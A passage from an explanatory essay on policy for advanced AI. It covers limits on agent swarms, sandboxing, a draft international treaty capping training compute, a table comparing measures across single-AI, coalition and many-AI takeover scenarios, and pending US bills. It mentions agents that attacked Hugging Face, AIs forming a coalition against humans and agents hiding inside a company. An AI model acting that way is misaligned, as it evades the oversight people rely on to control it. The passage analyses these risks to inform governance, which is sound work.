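Davenport (2026) goes further in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* and wants to outlaw large swarms. He thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, while OpenAI recently used about 10,000 on one mathematical problem. Such a ban could hinder research, and if it covered only deliberate teams, it would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were never meant to be a team. A better rule would limit how many agents could reach the same channel, whether or not anyone intended them to work together.

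Another way to contain agents is to give each one access only to what its task requires. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* recommends this and cites seL4, a small operating-system core mathematically proven to keep programs separate. An attacker who broke into one part of such a system would gain little control over the rest.

The same essay also suggests that AIs able to read each other's code before making a deal might solve problems that people can't, such as getting every company to slow down together. But this ability would also make it easier for AIs to form a coalition against humans.

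### An agreed halt

Governments could avoid choosing between one AI and many by agreeing not to build superintelligence yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty for this. The institute is a non-profit that wants development to stop, possibly for decades, until people know how to do it safely.

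The United States and China would lead the agreement. It would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times as much computing power as the ban would allow. People could keep using existing models.

Inspectors would track the world's AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. At 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second each, 16 chips would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the higher one. Someone with 16 hidden chips could therefore train a model past the lower threshold without approval, but would struggle to exceed the higher one.

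Better methods could make the limit less effective. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, after five years a permitted training run could produce what had once taken 32 times as much computing power. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some AI research, which is harder to inspect than a data centre. Rendall and colleagues think better methods will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware in the long run.

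Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. They admit that the full agreement would give up useful technology, expose secrets to inspectors and create some risk of authoritarian rule, though less than they expect on the present course. There isn't yet enough political support for the agreement.

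A halt that worked would delay a takeover by a new superintelligence, whether it acted alone or with allies. It would do less to prevent the gradual loss of control, because companies and governments could keep giving more decisions to the AIs they already had. It would also give countries a strong incentive to cheat, since one that secretly continued for three years while everyone else stopped might gain the kind of lead the agreement was meant to prevent.

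### Which measures help in all three scenarios?

| Measure | Single AI | AI coalition | Many AIs | Main danger or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | More dependence on one AI | Fewer possible members | Less pressure, unless it rents out its AI | Coup or first strike |
| International project | The same | The same | The same | Failure affects everyone |
| Selling internal models | Less likely | Little effect | May speed up handover | Dangerous abilities spread |
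| Training AIs to obey the law | Less likely if it works | Less likely if it works | Limited help | Rulers can change the law |
| Deterring attacks between AIs | Less likely | Little effect | Rivals last longer | AIs may unite instead |
| Different training | Less likely | Less likely | Fewer shared faults | More ways for one AI to fail |
| Rules for shared settings | Little effect | Harder to organise | Less reward for bad behaviour | Hard to enforce |
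| Deterrence between states | Less likely | Little effect | Little effect | War |
| Agreed halt | Delayed | Delayed | Partly delayed | Secret cheating, lost benefits |
| Shared safety research | Less likely | Less likely | Some help | Everyone may copy the same mistake |

Shared safety research is the most promising measure across the three scenarios because a country can begin without waiting for a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues argue that governments have the same reason to share alignment methods, since no state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. But if all developers adopted one method, a flaw in it could affect every leading AI. Developers would be safer sharing their findings while still testing more than one approach.

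Independent inspections and better computer security also help in all three scenarios, since they can reveal a hidden lead, contact between AIs, or a company that no longer understands its own systems. They don't require governments to decide how many developers there should be. But neither would remove the competitive pressure to replace people, so the many-AI scenario also calls for rules about which decisions people must keep making.

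### What are lawmakers doing?

In the United States, the main proposals concern inspections and the power to block dangerous models. In September 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described three efforts in the Senate: Kennedy's bill, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence and Josh Hawley's safety bill. Senators said none was advancing. The next day, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for binding standards and for independent examination of models both before internal use and before release.

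*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more serious proposals that Congress had by early December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. A rule that applies only at release would not stop a company from pulling ahead with a model it kept for itself. Licences can also favour large companies that can afford the paperwork, which would leave fewer developers.

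The SAFE AI Act would do more about secret leads, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could also check whether a company was following rules like Cotra's. The government could require limits on how fast AI abilities grow. This would be a small step towards a halt, though one country's limits wouldn't bind its rivals. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

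None of these bills is law. A White House body called the SI Force has moved faster, giving leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028. That is more than a year after Cotra expects agents to be able to hide inside an AI company.
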